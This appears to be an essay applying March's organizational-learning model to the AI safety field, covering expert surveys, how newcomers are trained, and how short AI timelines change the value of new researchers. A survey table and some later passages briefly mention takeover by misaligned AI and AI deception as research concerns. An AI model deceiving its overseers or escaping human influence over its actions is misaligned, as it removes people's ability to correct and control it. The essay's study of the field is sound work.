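The best available picture of opinion within the field is a few years old. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than expected:

| Question | Number on one side | Number on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like the language models of the time? | 7 roughly yes | 4 roughly no |
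| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a convincing account of how catastrophe could happen? | 7 yes, to some degree | 2 no |
| Will AI progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 likely | 1 unlikely |
| Is it a mistake to campaign for a pause in AI development? | 3 yes | 1 in favour of a pause |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every interview. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the interviews can't show how common disagreement was in the field. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organizations, took part. Everyone interviewed accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

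That shared premise matters because newcomers are most useful where everyone else agrees. Experts who disagree about language models can correct each other without newcomers. Eric Drexler, who has long written about the future of AI, argues that the field has its own unexamined belief that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal with a drive to survive. If he is right, the field needs people who have not learned to think of AI this way.

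Eight of the 17 experts thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leading figures. In March's model, such deference would reduce the variety of beliefs from the start. With 50 independent members, somebody is almost certainly right about each dimension. If all 50 adopted the beliefs of five leaders, the chance that nobody was right about a given dimension would be (2/3)^5, or 13%. On average, the organization could then never learn the truth on about four of the 30 dimensions.

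No newer survey seems to have repeated McLean's questions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports expert interviews on a narrower subject, the role of research on human beings in AI safety and AI ethics, and found that the divide between the two fields was still prominent. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe the fields as largely parallel, with safety researchers concentrating on deception and existential risk and ethics researchers on present harms such as social bias. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found a wide range of motives and results in AI safety research, and disputes the idea that the field is mainly about existential risk. So how varied the field looks depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

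### Changing how newcomers learn

Some proposals would change how newcomers are taught rather than how many there are. People who run introductory courses have worried that participants accept a conclusion without understanding the argument, or defer to the discussion leader. They suggest asking participants to make the strongest case for and against a claim, and inviting them to disagree.

In March's model nobody weighs reasons, so members adopt the code's false beliefs as readily as its true ones. Suppose that teaching the reasons changes this, because newcomers find the arguments for false beliefs less convincing. For the settled organization with 24 of 30 dimensions right, the chance that a newcomer outscores the code after four rounds of learning would be as follows:

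| Chance of adopting a true belief per round | Chance of adopting a false belief per round | Chance of outscoring the code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% |

Teaching everything more slowly preserves more variety, but newcomers then need about ten rounds instead of four to reach the same 4.5%. Teaching that helps them tell good arguments from bad ones does much better because they fill gaps in their knowledge quickly and keep more of their useful disagreements. The figures depend on false beliefs coming with weaker arguments. A persuasive but flawed argument would have the opposite effect, so there is reason to teach the best objections alongside it.

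*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules for the whole field, such as documenting claims, making research public and disclosing the results of attempts to find flaws. These rules would make it easier for someone without a reputation to show that an established researcher is wrong, though they wouldn't give newcomers different beliefs. They address the commenter's worry about recognizing good judgement, but they would also create more paperwork for everyone.

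The field could also keep its research groups partly independent, since partial independence preserved variety in several extensions of March's model. Separate fellowships would help preserve variety only if they taught different things.

Recruiting from other disciplines could bring in beliefs that are different and well tested. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield told McLean that many AI safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists. Researchers with a technical background often assume that everyone shares a fixed set of values, whereas social scientists see norms as something people create and keep changing through their dealings with one another. An AI system that followed a fixed list of values could then go wrong as society changed.

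People from other disciplines, however, have trouble getting in. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* reports that MATS fellows vary in age and formal credentials, but that in practice applicants need to have already produced some research. *Studying People to Study AI* warns of "human-washing", in which researchers add a superficial study of human subjects to make their work look sound. In March's terms, this would be like hiring people with different beliefs and leaving them out of the superior group.

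### How much time is left?

The drawbacks of variety come before its benefits, so its value depends on how much time the field has. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot.

If a newcomer corrects one of the field's errors, everyone who learns of the correction benefits from it for as long as their work still matters. Roughly, then,

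expected benefit = chance of a correction × people who use it × (time left − time needed to learn and correct)

Suppose the last step takes four rounds of learning. With five rounds left, people can use the correction for one round, and with 24 left, they can use it for 20. The second horizon is nearly five times as long but makes the correction 20 times as valuable, while the newcomer costs the same to train. On a short horizon, the field may do better to have its people apply what it already knows.

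This depends heavily on how long a round is. For someone who joins in January 2027, four rounds end in May 2027 if a round takes a month, but in January 2031 if it takes a year. In the second case, the newcomer could hardly help correct the field before the date in the forecast.

Short AI timelines are a stronger argument for teaching quickly than for admitting fewer people. In the settled organization, raising the socialization rate p1 from 0.5 to 0.9 makes newcomers most useful in the first round instead of the fourth and hardly lowers their chance of outscoring the code, but they don't stay that useful for long. A field that teaches quickly would therefore have to ask newcomers what they think soon after they arrive.

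The opposing argument is that AI changes so quickly that present knowledge may soon be wrong. Daniel Filan reminded McLean that many people once expected the first generally intelligent AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and only later turned to language models. Filan suspected that they might be making the same mistake again. Evan Hubinger, another of McLean's interviewees, said the early emphasis on theory made sense because there were no highly capable general-purpose AI systems to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical.

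Hubinger's example supports March's claim that a belief can be right at one time and wrong at another, but it also shows that a veteran can notice the change. Unlike the members of March's organization, AI safety researchers can run experiments to check their beliefs. Newcomers are more valuable where veterans can't easily test a belief or don't think to question it.

More newcomers will not help, however, if they all learned last year's views from the same course. AI systems might not add a variety of views either, since many researchers now consult the same few systems and may get similar advice.

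Which argument is stronger depends on four things that people could at least partly find out:

- How long newcomers take to make their first useful correction.
- How often the field's assumptions go out of date, and whether veterans or newcomers notice first.
- How much useful work experienced people give up to train them.
- Whether the field's beliefs will still affect important decisions once AI can do most of the research.

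Organizations could investigate the second by asking both newcomers and veterans to predict the results of planned experiments, before the newcomers start their training. If newcomers did better on some kinds of question, the field would know where to listen to them, without relying on anyone's reputation. This wouldn't work for questions about systems that don't exist yet.

The last of the four is the hardest. If AI takes over research in 2027, the value of a correction in 2028 depends on whether people can still influence what AI does. The correction is worthless if they can't, but it could be worth more than any earlier one if they still decide which safety tests an AI must pass or whether to release it. A forecast of when AI will be able to do research therefore doesn't show when the field's own learning will stop mattering.

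### Why the model cannot give a best growth rate

Researchers could add growth to March's program and find the growth rate that gives the highest score, but the answer would depend on how many rounds of learning fit into a year, how much of the code is false, and how quickly teaching gets worse as more people arrive. Nobody has these numbers, and different values can reverse the result, as they do for the effect of overstretched mentors.

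The model's score leaves out much of what the field cares about, so better measurements would not be enough. Every true belief counts equally in the score, but one mistake about whether an AI system is safe to release could matter more than all the other beliefs together. The score also omits the work researchers get done and the time leading researchers lose. Someone would first have to decide how much research now is worth giving up for better-informed research later, and March's model offers no basis for that decision.
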